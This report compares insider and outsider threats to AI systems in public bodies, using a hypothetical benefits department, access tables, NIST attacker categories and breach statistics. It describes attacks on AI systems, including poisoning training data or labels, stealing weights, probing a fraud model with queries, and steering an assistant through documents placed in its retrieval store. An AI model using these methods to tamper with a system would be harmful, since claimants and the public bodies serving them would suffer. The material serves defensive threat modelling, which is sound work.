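# Insider threats to AI systems in public bodies, compared with attacks from outside

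## Insiders, outsiders and the parts of a public body's AI system

Insider threat is the chance that a person's authorised access to an organisation leads to harm, whether through intent, carelessness or manipulation by someone else. Tax offices, benefits agencies, hospitals, police forces and defence ministries now run AI on records about much of the population. Many people have legitimate access to these systems, including staff, contractors, suppliers' engineers and administrators. Outside attackers often want the same records and models, but they must first gain access to the systems.

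Planners compare insider and outsider threats in a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what those people can reach and know, what they want, and how they could get it. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, lists a missing threat model first among the risks at the design stage of an AI project. A team that hasn't recorded who can alter the training data may well spend its whole security budget on the login page and leave the data unprotected.

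### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of insider threat start from authorised access, but they differ on whether to include former staff, people who have only inside knowledge, and honest mistakes.

The US government counts mistakes as insider threats. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps federal agencies set up insider threat programmes, describes the threat in its fact sheet as coming from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly" their authorised access. "Unwittingly" includes people who meant no harm. The fact sheet ties the threat to national security, though. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has one definition of *insider threat* with that limit and another that adds harm to individuals and to an organisation's own operations. The broader definition suits a tax or benefits office better, since the people hurt there are mostly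 taxpayers and claimants.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insiders more broadly still. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and gives vendors, custodians and repair staff as examples. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines an insider in the present tense, as a person with authorised access. Taken literally, CISA's wording includes an engineer who left ten years ago and still remembers how a model worked, which makes the category almost impossible to manage. A workable definition for a threat model is anyone with current or recent authorised access, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Recent leavers should count because their accounts may still work and their knowledge is fresh.

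*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about AI, defines a human insider differently, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. This definition fits spies and thieves much better than it fits a tired caseworker who attaches the wrong file, a mistake that is easy to make when using an AI system in a busy office.

It helps to separate insiders by intent. A malicious insider means to do harm or to profit, like an official who uses an AI search tool to find an ex-partner's address. A careless insider has neither aim, but might paste a claimant's medical letter into the wrong tool because it is quicker. A manipulated insider is tricked or threatened into doing what an attacker wants, like an administrator who resets a password for a caller with a cloned voice. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides insider acts slightly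 differently, into malicious, complacent and unintentional. In a January 2026 statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*, the agency named personal gain and revenge as motives for malicious insiders. It also linked carelessness to attacks from outside, warning that negligence and simple errors can create openings for adversaries.

Security vendors often call the third group "compromised". In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Morey Haber of BeyondTrust uses the word for insiders whose credentials or devices an attacker has taken over. Several of the experts in that article, including Haber, work for companies that sell products for this problem. The label obscures a useful distinction between a manipulated employee, who does something and might refuse if suspicious, and an employee whose password a criminal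 has bought, who does nothing. In the second case, the attacker is an outsider using an insider's account. Some of the same experts also count AI agents as insiders, meaning models that use their own credentials to take actions through other software.

### Attackers from outside

External attackers have no authorised access, so they must obtain it or work through whatever is open to the public, such as an online claim form or a chatbot. NCSC-IE divides them into state-aligned groups, which tend to have money and skill, and non-state attackers, such as criminals and hacktivists, who act for profit or for a cause.

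Lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier to attackers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to the US Congress from its audit office, describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check switched on. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password appears in the system's records as a legitimate user.

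Outsiders usually lack local knowledge. An insider may know which spreadsheet feeds the model, who is on leave, and which alerts nobody reads. But there are far more outsiders, they can try repeatedly, and an employer cannot discipline or dismiss them.

### What there is to attack

Two kinds of AI are common in government offices. Scoring models estimate how likely something is, such as fraud in a claim. Assistants that run on language models answer staff questions in ordinary prose.

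Both begin with training data, the past examples from which a model learns. Training uses those examples to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who holds the weights can run or alter a copy of the model. An assistant has further parts. Its system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user writes to it. Its retrieval store is the collection of documents it searches for answers. Connectors let it look things up or make changes in other software, such as the case-management system. Logs record who asked what and how the assistant responded.

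Security specialists classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, and CISA's definition of insider harm uses all three terms. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. Integrity means that it stays correct and only people with permission can change it. Availability means that it works when someone needs it. The table applies these terms to each part of the AI system, with an imagined public body in every row.

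| Part and setting | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: a tax authority's past audits | Taxpayers' incomes and audit results leak | False "compliant" labels teach the model to pass over one kind of evasion | Analysts cannot retrain the model after a change in tax law |
| Model weights: a police face-matching model | A thief runs a private copy and tests disguises on it | The altered model misses one chosen face | Officers go back to comparing photographs by eye |
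| System prompt: an immigration office's chatbot | Users learn which questions trigger a referral to an official | A changed line gives every applicant the wrong deadline | The chatbot runs without its restrictions, or stops |
| Retrieval store: a public hospital's guidelines and letters | A routine question brings up another ward's patient letter | One edited dosage page produces wrong answers across the hospital | Staff get answers with no guideline behind them |
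| Connectors: a defence ministry's link to its supply system | Someone copies the stored credentials and reads stock levels | False orders enter the supply chain | Clerks type in every order by hand |
| Logs: a council's social-care assistant | Family details that staff typed in become readable | A deleted line hides who looked up a neighbour | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed decision |

The parts listed in the rows are connected, so access to one can give an attacker a way to reach another. An attacker can sometimes learn about the training data without opening the database, by querying the finished model and working backwards from its outputs, which NCSC-IE lists as model inversion. Language models also cannot reliably distinguish genuine instructions from other text in a document, so a person who can add a document to the retrieval store may be able to steer the assistant. In a public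 body, that can include members of the public, whose letters and attachments end up on file.

Integrity deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a model with slightly wrong weights goes on producing plausible scores, whereas a stolen database may turn up for sale and people complain within minutes when a server fails. The danger also continues after launch. In *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA told federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure that data security and integrity risks run from development and testing through to daily operation.

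### What CISA's 2026 guide covers on AI

CISA published the first revision of its 2020 Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026. The guide is a general manual for the security and personnel staff who run insider programmes, and much of the new material concerns remote work, visitor screening and hostile departures. It also has new content on AI, but press accounts of that content conflict.

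*CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) says the guide covers the use of AI to "manipulate or deceive" people inside an organisation. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the same phrase to the agency and adds that the new material makes no broader assessment of AI's role in insider incidents. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) agrees, and calls the narrow scope a reasonable starting point that leaves out the risks AI systems themselves create. On this reading, the guide treats AI as a tool that outsiders use against staff.

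By contrast, the AI section of Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* puts insiders first. It warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data (add or change examples so that the model learns something false), alter a model's parameters, or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. It then covers phishing messages and deepfakes from outside. The article also lists CISA's advice, which is to train employees on AI use, secure existing tools, classify sensitive data, and review the agreements that govern each system.

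Security Today's account is probably more accurate. It includes specifics that the narrower accounts lack, such as an average containment time of 81 days for insider incidents, which suggests that the reporter read the guide itself. The other outlets stay close to the phrase in CISA's announcement. This is an inference, and only the guide's text can settle the question. Either way, data poisoning belongs in a threat model, because anyone who can write to the training data can poison it. None of these accounts reports any CISA guidance on AI agents, and SecureWorld warns organisations against assuming that the guide covers them.

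### What is different about public bodies

Most of this would apply to a bank too, but claimants who distrust a benefits agency cannot go elsewhere as a bank's customers can. They give the agency details of their income, illnesses, addresses and family circumstances because the law requires it or because they need the payment. The agency's decisions also have legal force. If somebody tampers with a fraud score, the agency may stop a claimant's payments or open an investigation, and its decision stands until an official or a tribunal overturns it.

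Suppliers do much of the technical work, so many of the most powerful insiders work for another employer. US policy on classified work addresses this. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains that the national standards count contract personnel as employees, and it advises agencies to settle who will monitor contractors' activity and how a contractor's own insider threat programme will fit with the agency's. The *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees security-cleared contractors, restates that those firms must run such programmes.

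NCSC-IE notes that insider risk rises where expertise is scarce, and six of the twelve respondents to its survey named a lack of skilled staff as a challenge. If only two people in a department understand the model, both will probably have very wide access, and when one is away nobody can check the other's work.

Some public servants go through vetting that few private employers could match, but it depends more on access to secrets than on how much harm a person could do. The US insider threat programme rests on an executive order for agencies that hold classified information, and the National Insider Threat Task Force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies on their progress towards its 26 minimum standards. Yet harm done through an unclassified benefits database can ruin lives. The task force says the same practices can protect sensitive unclassified systems, but for many agencies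 this use is optional. Vetting also screens for disloyalty and vulnerability to pressure, and does little to prevent honest mistakes.

The EU's AI Act, as NCSC-IE summarises it, requires organisations to disclose how their AI systems function. Citizens need that information to challenge a decision, but fraudsters can read it too, so disclosure narrows the gap in knowledge between outsiders and insiders. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because secrecy would not protect against insiders, who already know how the system works.

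### The benefits department

A hypothetical government benefits department, with invented figures, illustrates the comparison. It has 10,000 staff and two AI systems. One is a model that gives each claim a fraud score, and investigators receive the claims with high scores. The other is an assistant that 6,000 caseworkers use to search policy documents and case files. Twelve data scientists can change the fraud model, five platform administrators look after the accounts and servers, and 30 engineers from a supplier maintain the software.

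In total, 47 people have deep technical access, and nearly two thirds of them work for the supplier. The 6,000 caseworkers see far more of the claimants, though they can do much less to the models. Nearly 4,000 other employees share the same buildings and network but have no direct route to either system.

Suppose someone wants to keep a batch of false claims away from the investigators. If that person is one of the 12 data scientists, she can already reach the training data and knows which details raise a claim's score. Perhaps in return for a bribe, she relabels some old fraud cases as honest before the next retraining. This might take an afternoon and should leave a log entry under her name. A fraud gang with the same aim can reach only the public claim form. It knows what the department publishes and what it can learn by submitting claims that differ in one detail and seeing which go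 through unchecked. That could take months, and investigators will catch some of the claimants along the way. But the department cannot revoke the gang's access, because the form has to stay open to everyone.

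## Mapping who can reach the data, the model and the tools

The 47 people with deep technical access in the benefits department cannot all do the same things, so the first step in building a threat model is to draw up a table of assets and roles. It records who can query, read, change or release each asset.

Querying an asset means sending it an input and getting its output. Reading it means opening the asset itself, such as the file that holds a model's weights. Changing it includes adding to it, and releasing it means putting a new version into live use. These powers often belong to different people. A caseworker who queries the assistant all day may never see its system prompt, and a data scientist who changes the fraud model may need someone else to release it.

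The map's entries should come from the accounts and permissions on the systems, because a job description records only what somebody ought to be able to reach. NCSC-IE's list of things for public bodies to check includes administrator and developer access levels, suppliers' support access, the keys that programs use to identify themselves, and service accounts, which are logins that belong to software rather than to a person.

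### The table for the benefits department

The entries below, like the department, are hypothetical. The table also includes an outside firm whose staff label old claims as fraudulent or honest to train the fraud model.

| Role | Training data and labels | Fraud model | Assistant and its system prompt | Retrieval store | Connectors | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker (6,000) | Change (adds case records) | Query (sees referrals, not scores) | Query | Read, change (adds case notes) | Query, through the assistant | None |
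| Data scientist (12) | Read, change | Query, read, change | None | None | None | Read |
| Platform administrator (5) | Read, change | Read, change, release | Read, change, release | Read, change | Read, change, release | Read, change |
| Supplier engineer (30) | None | Read, change | Read, change, release | Read | Read, change | Read |
| Outside data labeller | Read a sample, change its labels | None | None | None | None | None |
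| Claimant | Change (adds own claim) | Query (sees what happens to own claim) | None | Change (adds letters and attachments) | None | None |
| Foreign intelligence service | None at first | None at first | None at first | None at first | None at first | None at first |

The columns show how many people could do the same damage. All 47 technical people can change the fraud model, and 35 of them can both change and release the assistant's system prompt on their own. Only the five administrators can alter the logs, but they can also alter everything else, so any one of them could change a model and then delete the record of the change. The training data is the most exposed asset, because everyone who files a claim adds a record that a later version of the model may learn from.

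The model learns what fraud looks like from the labels, so the outside labeller could do harm despite having access to only one asset and no models. *FRAME* (2025), a questionnaire for assessing risks to machine learning systems, has one question on how easily an attacker could add or alter training examples and a separate one on how easily they could corrupt the labelling. The answer depends partly on how much of the data the firm labels. Suppose it labels 1% of the department's past claims. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) use the same figure as an example in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and point out that most academic attacks need access to more data than that. This is somewhat reassuring, but a labeller who handles every claim of one rare type could still distort how the model treats that type.

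The foreign intelligence service in the last row starts with no access, but it can gain the access listed in any other row by recruiting someone in that row or taking over their account. If it wants to alter a system, the five administrators and 30 supplier engineers are better targets than the 6,000 caseworkers, but almost any caseworker could look up a dissident's address for it. The department should not expect to keep a determined service out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a state's intelligence service.

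### How security research describes an attacker

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning also describe attackers by their capabilities and their knowledge of the system. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences, lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive models, such as the fraud model, and four for attackers of generative models, such as the assistant. The next table matches these capabilities with the department's roles. The matching is an interpretation, since NIST describes attackers in general, not the staff of a public body.

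| Capability in NIST's terms | Who starts with it | What anyone else must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Query access: sending inputs and seeing outputs | Caseworkers, for the assistant; claimants, for the fraud model, one claim at a time | Take over a caseworker's account to reach the assistant |
| Testing data control: shaping the inputs that a live model receives | Claimants and caseworkers | File a claim |
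| Resource control: editing documents that the assistant will read | Caseworkers and administrators; claimants, through their letters | Send the department a letter |
| Training data control: adding or altering examples | Data scientists, administrators and labellers; claimants, for their own claims | Break into the data store, or file many claims |
| Source code control: altering the software that trains or runs the model | Data scientists and supplier engineers | Break into the supplier, or tamper with a library it uses |
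| Model control: altering the weights | Data scientists, administrators and supplier engineers | Steal one of their logins and find the right server |

The remaining item on NIST's list concerns labels, which some attackers cannot control even though they can add training examples. A claimant, for example, decides what her claim contains, but the department decides whether it was fraudulent. The outside labeller can choose the labels but not what the claims contain.

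A white-box attacker knows everything about a system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. That makes sense for outsiders, but a data scientist who helped to build the fraud model has white-box knowledge of it. A threat model that includes insiders therefore has to treat white-box attacks as an ordinary possibility.

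The same point limits a common criticism of this research. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that academic papers often assume the attacker has too much access. Many papers assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data or send very large numbers of queries, whereas the respondents' systems generally let people query the model and see its outputs, or gave them no access at all. This is a good reason to discount some laboratory attacks when the attacker is a member of the public, but not when the attacker is on the staff. The survey grouped a company's employees with its clients, so it cannot show how much access employees have, and a data scientist or administrator may well have all the access that the papers assume.

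*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers on machine learning systems can help one another, separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data, which NIST's definition of white-box combines. This suits an access table better, because the supplier engineers in the benefits department can read the fraud model's weights but not its training data. *SoK* also grades how many queries an attacker can send and how much each answer reveals, from the decision alone to a confidence score for every possible outcome.

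Their list of eight roles in building and running a model is a useful check on the table's rows. Data owners supply raw data, which data providers turn into training and test sets. Code providers write the software libraries, model providers publish designs or ready-trained models, and a model trainer combines these. The finished model belongs to a model owner, and a service provider runs it for clients. All eight can attack: for example, a code provider can hide malicious code in a library, and a client can copy what the model does by querying it.

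Most of these roles have a counterpart in the benefits department's table, but the table still needs rows for code providers outside the supplier and for the company that trained the language model behind the assistant. The volunteers who maintain an open-source library, for example, can change the software the department runs without having an account there.

### Why the same attack has fewer steps from inside

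An outsider must first gain the access that an insider starts with. To steal the fraud model, an outsider has to identify an employee with the right permissions, obtain a password, get past the second login check, find the server that holds the model and copy the file out. A data scientist who already has the login and knows where the file is only has to copy it.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists privacy attacks, most of which infer what a model or its training data contains. An attacker with direct access doesn't need these methods and can just take the model or the data. In the paper, the attacker gets that access through a conventional cyberattack, a step an insider can skip.

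Outsiders who cannot break in can still use the public interface as legitimate users, as *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) points out, and this access can be enough to attack the model. NIST reports that recent techniques for fooling a classifier through queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program could send 1,000 queries to an online service in minutes, but a claimant who can file one claim a month would need 83 years to submit that many. A gang attacking the fraud model this way would therefore need many false identities.

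The insider's head start disappears when the target is open to everyone. In the second half of 2020, according to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US state workforce agencies relied on. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of someone else, in order to claim unemployment benefits. They did not have to break into anything, because the check existed for the public to use. (The figure counts attempts that ID.me noticed, so it does not show how many people got through.)

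Attacks that take fewer steps are also not necessarily more common. A data scientist who steals the model would be one of 12 obvious suspects and could lose a salary and perhaps a pension, while a criminal abroad may risk very little by trying.

An outsider can also skip steps by finding a partner who has the missing access. In one experiment by Duddu and colleagues, an attacker tried to tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the people in a model's training photographs. The attacker was right 70% of the time using models trained without any contact with the target model, and at least 98% of the time using copies that a partner had made by querying it.

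Another experiment is closer to an insider helping an outsider. A partner with full access to the model reconstructed some of its training records and passed them to a second attacker. When these records made up three quarters of the second attacker's data, accuracy at telling a 50% share of one sex from a 90% share rose from 63% to 88%. More reconstructed data did not always help. In attempts to tell whether a particular image had been in the training data, the benefit was smaller at three quarters than at half, perhaps because errors in the reconstructions added up.

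A partner helps an attacker only by supplying something the attacker lacks. Someone who can read the weights does not need to copy the model through queries, and someone with the full training data does not need to infer what is in it. So the department's data scientists could work alone, while a claimant would gain a great deal from a friend on the staff. The experiments used small photographs, mostly of faces, and Duddu and colleagues call their method for predicting which partnerships will work a heuristic. The size of the gain could be quite different for benefit claims.

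### A hard case: the caseworker who can only query

Caseworkers can read case files that claimants cannot, which makes them a serious privacy risk. It is much less clear that they have an advantage over claimants in attacking the fraud model. A caseworker sees whether a claim goes to an investigator, but not its score, and a claimant eventually finds out much the same about her own claim. Both would be black-box attackers who see only a decision and cannot alter the model.

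The caseworker and the claimant do differ in how many decisions they see. If a caseworker handles 20 claims a day (another invented figure), she sees about 4,400 decisions in a working year, while a claimant sees one or two. Some of those claims will later become training data, so the caseworker also knows part of the training data. Duddu and colleagues' categories cover both differences. But she cannot choose what goes into the claims unless she falsifies them, so her 4,400 observations are less useful than 4,400 queries she designed herself.

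Her larger advantage is that she knows the benefit rules well, knows which claims officials check by hand, and perhaps knows that investigators rarely pursue anything under £500. If she tells a friend to claim £480, he may escape investigation whatever score the fraud model gives him. They could therefore beat the department's fraud controls without fooling the model, which is a good argument for CISA's decision to count knowledge as well as access.

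A caseworker who does her job properly and remembers which claims get checked would be hard to catch, because nothing in the logs would distinguish her from her colleagues. She would fit what security researchers call an honest-but-curious attacker, one who follows the prescribed procedure and exploits whatever it reveals.

The advantage caseworkers get from what they know is easy to exaggerate. Claimants can compare notes online, much of the rulebook is public, and the £500 habit stops being useful as soon as investigators drop it. On balance, a threat model should rank a caseworker close to a claimant for attacks on the fraud model, but well above a claimant for getting round the checks around it. An extra column in the access table, showing what people in each role know, would record this difference.

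### How the table goes wrong

An access table can be wrong on the day somebody completes it, and it becomes less accurate as people and software come and go.

A row understates how many people have access if it leaves out forgotten supplier accounts. Suppose eight engineers leave the supplier over two years and nobody tells the department. Their accounts still work, for them and for anyone who obtains their passwords. NCSC-IE warns that this kind of login sprawl is common. The department can find the mistake by asking the supplier for a current list of names and comparing it with the live accounts, which here would show 38 accounts for 30 engineers.

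Shared service accounts cause a different problem, because even a correct table may not help. If all five administrators and the program that retrains the fraud model every night use the same login, the logs will show that the login changed the model but not who was using it. Signs that people are using the program's login include activity when the program does not run and connections from a laptop instead of the server. The simplest test of whether an account has too many users is to pick a recent change and see whether anyone can say who made it.

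Retired models are often missing from the table, since people list the systems they use. When the data scientists replace the fraud model, they might keep the old version and its training data on a server in case the new one fails. NCSC-IE lists unsecured retired models and datasets among the risks at the end of a system's life, along with leftover logs and outputs. An old fraud model would still be valuable to a fraudster. NIST describes attacks that people develop on a substitute model and then use against the real one, and last year's version would probably make an excellent substitute. To find retired models, the department can search its storage for model files that no running service uses, and check whether old web addresses still return scores.

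The assistant can make the table wrong in two ways, depending on whose permissions it uses to search for documents. For example, a manager may have given all staff access to a folder of disciplinary letters many years ago because it was quicker than choosing names. Few staff opened the folder because few knew it existed. If the assistant searches with the permissions of the person asking, it can now find those letters for any caseworker who types a colleague's name. The caseworker always had access, but the assistant has made the letters easy to find. NCSC-IE says more generally that overly permissive access and uncontrolled document sharing raise the risk of AI systems exposing sensitive data.

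The problem is worse if the assistant searches with its own service account and that account can open everything. Caseworkers then gain access they never had, even if the permissions on every folder are correct. The table should give the assistant its own row, and each caseworker's entry for the retrieval store should be as broad as the assistant's.

The department can tell the two problems apart with a pair of test accounts, one with an ordinary caseworker's permissions and one with almost none. The tester uses both to ask the assistant the same questions about salaries, disciplinary cases and a colleague's benefit claim. If only the caseworker's account gets an answer it should not have, the folder permissions are probably too broad. If both accounts get the same confidential answer, the assistant is probably not applying the user's permissions.

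## Estimating how often insiders and outsiders cause harm

An access table records what people could do, but a threat model also needs an estimate of how often they do it. According to recent figures, insiders cause between 30% and 45% of data breaches in public bodies, and most of those insiders made a mistake. These figures don't cover tampering with AI systems, so a department that wants to compare insiders and outsiders on tampering has to make its own estimates, then check how much its conclusions depend on them.

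### Breach figures for government

The largest collection of cases is in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest Data Breach Investigations Report from the US telecoms company. Almost a hundred organisations contribute to it, including police forces, insurance brokers and firms that investigate breaches. The cases run from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Public administration had 2,410 breaches. Outsiders caused 56% of them and insiders 44%.

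Most of that 44% came from staff mistakes, which made up 31% of the sector's breaches. In 88% of the mistakes, someone sent information to the wrong person. Subtracting the mistakes leaves about 13% for what Verizon calls privilege misuse, in which insiders knowingly break the rules. Of the misuse cases, 82% involved data mishandling, such as sending files through an unapproved channel, and 18% involved privilege abuse, the deliberate use of legitimate access for an improper purpose. By this estimate, privilege abuse accounts for only about 2% of the sector's breaches, or roughly 55 of the 2,410. This probably undercounts malicious insiders, because some of the people who mishandled data may have meant to sell it.

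Businesses and federal agencies covered by Australia's Privacy Act must notify the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, of any breach likely to cause serious harm, so its figures include only the more serious cases. The OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports 1,205 notifications for that year, 118 of them from the Australian Government.

iTnews' *Gov reported 44 cyber breaches in first six months of 2024* breaks down the government cases by cause for January to June 2024. Federal agencies reported 63 breaches. They attributed 41 to impersonation or social engineering (tricking people into breaking security procedures), 17 to human error, two to a "rogue employee or insider threat", two to system faults and one to a cyber incident. The agencies reported 100 breaches in the next six months, and Annan Boag, a general manager at the OAIC, attributed 60 of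 them to impersonation or social engineering.

| Source and period | Sample | What counts as a case | Outsiders | Staff mistakes | Deliberate misuse by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, public administration, October 2024 to November 2025 | 2,410 breaches | Confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party | 56% | 31% | About 13%, mostly data mishandling |
| OAIC figures in iTnews, Australian federal agencies, January to June 2024 | 63 notifications | A breach likely to cause serious harm | 67% | 27% | 3% |

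Disciplinary records would measure more directly how often tax or benefits staff look up people they shouldn't, but neither set of figures includes them. A tax office that sacks a clerk for reading a neighbour's file may not have to notify anyone if it decides that serious harm was unlikely. The two rogue employees are the closest these figures come to an official count, and two cases are far too few to estimate a rate from. A benefits department would learn more from its own personnel files.

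Figures for malicious insiders vary less when they cover every sector. Rogue employees accounted for 27 of the 595 notifications in OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025). A year later they accounted for 34 of 670, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*. Both shares are close to 5%, and Verizon puts privilege misuse at just under 4% of breaches across all sectors.

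### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from differences in who reports breaches. Insiders appear in 30% of the sector's breaches in Verizon's *Public Administration (NAISC 92)*, from the 2023 edition, and in 59% in Verizon's *Public Administration (NAICS 92)*, from the 2024 edition. The share rose after organisations with a legal duty to report breaches began contributing cases, and changes in civil servants' behaviour surely don't explain such a large rise in one year. Differences in reporting may also explain why insiders cause 44% of breaches in government but only 1% in retail, since a shop probably won't report sending a receipt to the wrong customer. Verizon warns that few contributors supply government cases and that public bodies often have to report more types of incident.

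The insider share can also fall without staff behaving any better. In early 2021, human error caused 74% of the 34 breaches that Australian government agencies reported, according to FST Media's *Human error behind 74pc of govt data breaches*. By early 2024 the share was 27%. The number of breaches caused by human error fell less sharply, from about 25 to 17, but impersonation cases had increased the total.

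Different parts of government also have different problems. State agencies in New South Wales report to their own regulator, and IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) attributes most of their 87 notifications in the second half of 2025 to human error. The agencies can select more than one cause for each breach, whereas the OAIC assigns only the dominant one. If a clerk falls for a phishing email and a thief uses her password, a New South Wales agency can record both the mistake and the attack.

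Attacks that use stolen staff passwords usually count as external. The OAIC classes phishing, password guessing and stolen logins as cyber incidents, and they made up 151 of the 247 cyber incidents across all sectors in the second half of 2024. In Verizon's public administration figures, hacking played a part in 38% of breaches, and attackers used stolen credentials in 59% of the hacking cases, or about 22% of all the sector's breaches. Adding this to the insiders' 44% suggests that roughly two thirds of breaches involved legitimate access, whoever was using it. Counting password thieves as outsiders makes sense for assigning blame, but it is misleading for a department that wants to know how much harm a caseworker's account could do.

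The Australian impersonation cases differ because the attackers mostly did not need a staff account. They typically posed as a customer and used genuine identity details to get into that customer's account, according to GovTech Review's *Government data breaches have increased this year*. At a benefits department, an attacker would log in as a claimant and perhaps redirect that person's payments.

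None of these figures include undetected misuse, which probably involves more insiders than outsiders. Ransomware victims find out when they receive a demand for money, but a caseworker who reads her ex-husband's file leaves a log entry that looks like any other. Agencies can also take a long time to find the breaches they do detect. According to GovTech Review, 87% of the Australian Government's notifications in early 2024 concerned incidents that the agency identified more than 30 days after they happened. Agencies are also slow to report what they find, as the headline of Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) indicates.

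Few datasets record whether AI was involved. Verizon sorts what attackers and staff do into seven categories, including hacking, misuse and error. None is specific to AI, though Verizon separately studies attackers' use of AI and staff use of unapproved AI tools. The OAIC's list of causes has no AI category either. A larger gap is that both organisations define a breach in terms of the exposure of data, so their figures are a reasonable guide to leaks but almost no guide to tampering. For example, if a data scientist relabels old fraud cases as honest, no data leaks, so neither set of breach figures would include her sabotage.

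### How much harm each case does

A tally of breaches counts a misdirected letter the same as a stolen database. The OAIC also publishes the number of people affected by each kind of breach, for all sectors together. In the second half of 2024, the median breach by a rogue employee affected 18 people and the average was 416. For cyber incidents, the median was 182 and the average was 15,357. The median breach caused by human error affected one person.

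Multiplying the averages by the number of cases gives about 3.8 million people affected by cyber incidents and about 11,000 by rogue employees. A few very large attacks probably account for most of the difference, and OAIC (2026) reported in October that large-scale breaches were still increasing. The difference is a strong reason to take outside attackers seriously even where insiders cause nearly as many breaches. But the number of people affected is a poor measure of harm in some of the worst insider cases, such as when an official gives a violent man his former partner's new address and only one person is affected.

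Companies that sell security products fund the most widely quoted surveys of what breaches and insider incidents cost. IBM funds the annual *Cost of a Data Breach* survey. In its 2026 edition, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, the average breach cost $4.56 million when the data was on an organisation's own premises and $5.38 million when it was in the public cloud. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insiders, funds the Ponemon Institute's survey of what insider incidents cost.

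The vendors that pay for these surveys gain when the figures are high. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but people quote them without mentioning who paid. Even the Australian regulator's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025* quotes an IBM estimate. Verizon also sells security services, though it publishes its definitions and sample sizes. The surveys are also a poor fit for government because they count the business that companies lose when customers leave.

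### What the Irish assessment adds

Ireland's assessment of AI security in public bodies addresses the subject more directly than any breach count, but it contains very little evidence about frequency. NCSC-IE sent its survey to 77 people and received 12 replies, from people in eight government departments and four agencies. Eleven of the 12 were concerned about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. Nine were concerned about model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself.

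The survey had only 12 replies, so one different answer would change a result by about eight percentage points, and people who worry about AI security may have been more likely to respond. It also measured how concerned officials were, and people can be very concerned about something that rarely happens. It cannot show whether officials worry more about insiders or outsiders, because malicious employees were not among the nine risks it covered.

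NCSC-IE also describes five hypothetical scenarios, one for each stage in the life of an AI system. Outside attackers cause the harm in three, which involve a hospital's diagnostic tool, a tax-filing system and a water company's monitoring. Only one of the five has a malicious insider. In the remaining scenario, consultants choose a model for a foreign ministry on cost and performance and don't notice that it favours a foreign state. They are careless insiders, although NCSC-IE does not call them that.

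A disgruntled employee of the organisation that runs the electricity grid has legitimate access to the AI system it uses to forecast demand and distribute power. The employee alters the records of customers' past electricity use, so the AI produces misleading forecasts. It then sends power to the wrong places, causing shortages in some areas and overloads in others. The unstable grid endangers the technicians working on it, and regulators open investigations.

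The attack is plausible because it needs no technical skill beyond the employee's ordinary job. The breach figures don't include attacks like this, since the employee steals nothing. The motive seems to be uncommon, though. Verizon found a grudge behind 4% of privilege misuse breaches across all sectors, compared with 33% for money and 60% for convenience. The assessment's scenarios illustrate the risks at each stage and have no probabilities attached, so one scenario in five is not an estimate of how often the attack happens.

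### A worked example

Without real figures for tampering, the benefits department can roughly estimate the expected number of successes in a year by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds. All the inputs here are invented.

Suppose each of the 12 data scientists has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to corrupt the fraud model in a given year, which comes to 0.012 attempts a year in total. Each attempt has a 70% chance of success because they can already edit the training data. Suppose also that outsiders make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success because they have to break in first.

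- Insider tampering: 0.012 × 0.7 = 0.0084 successes a year, or one in about 119 years.
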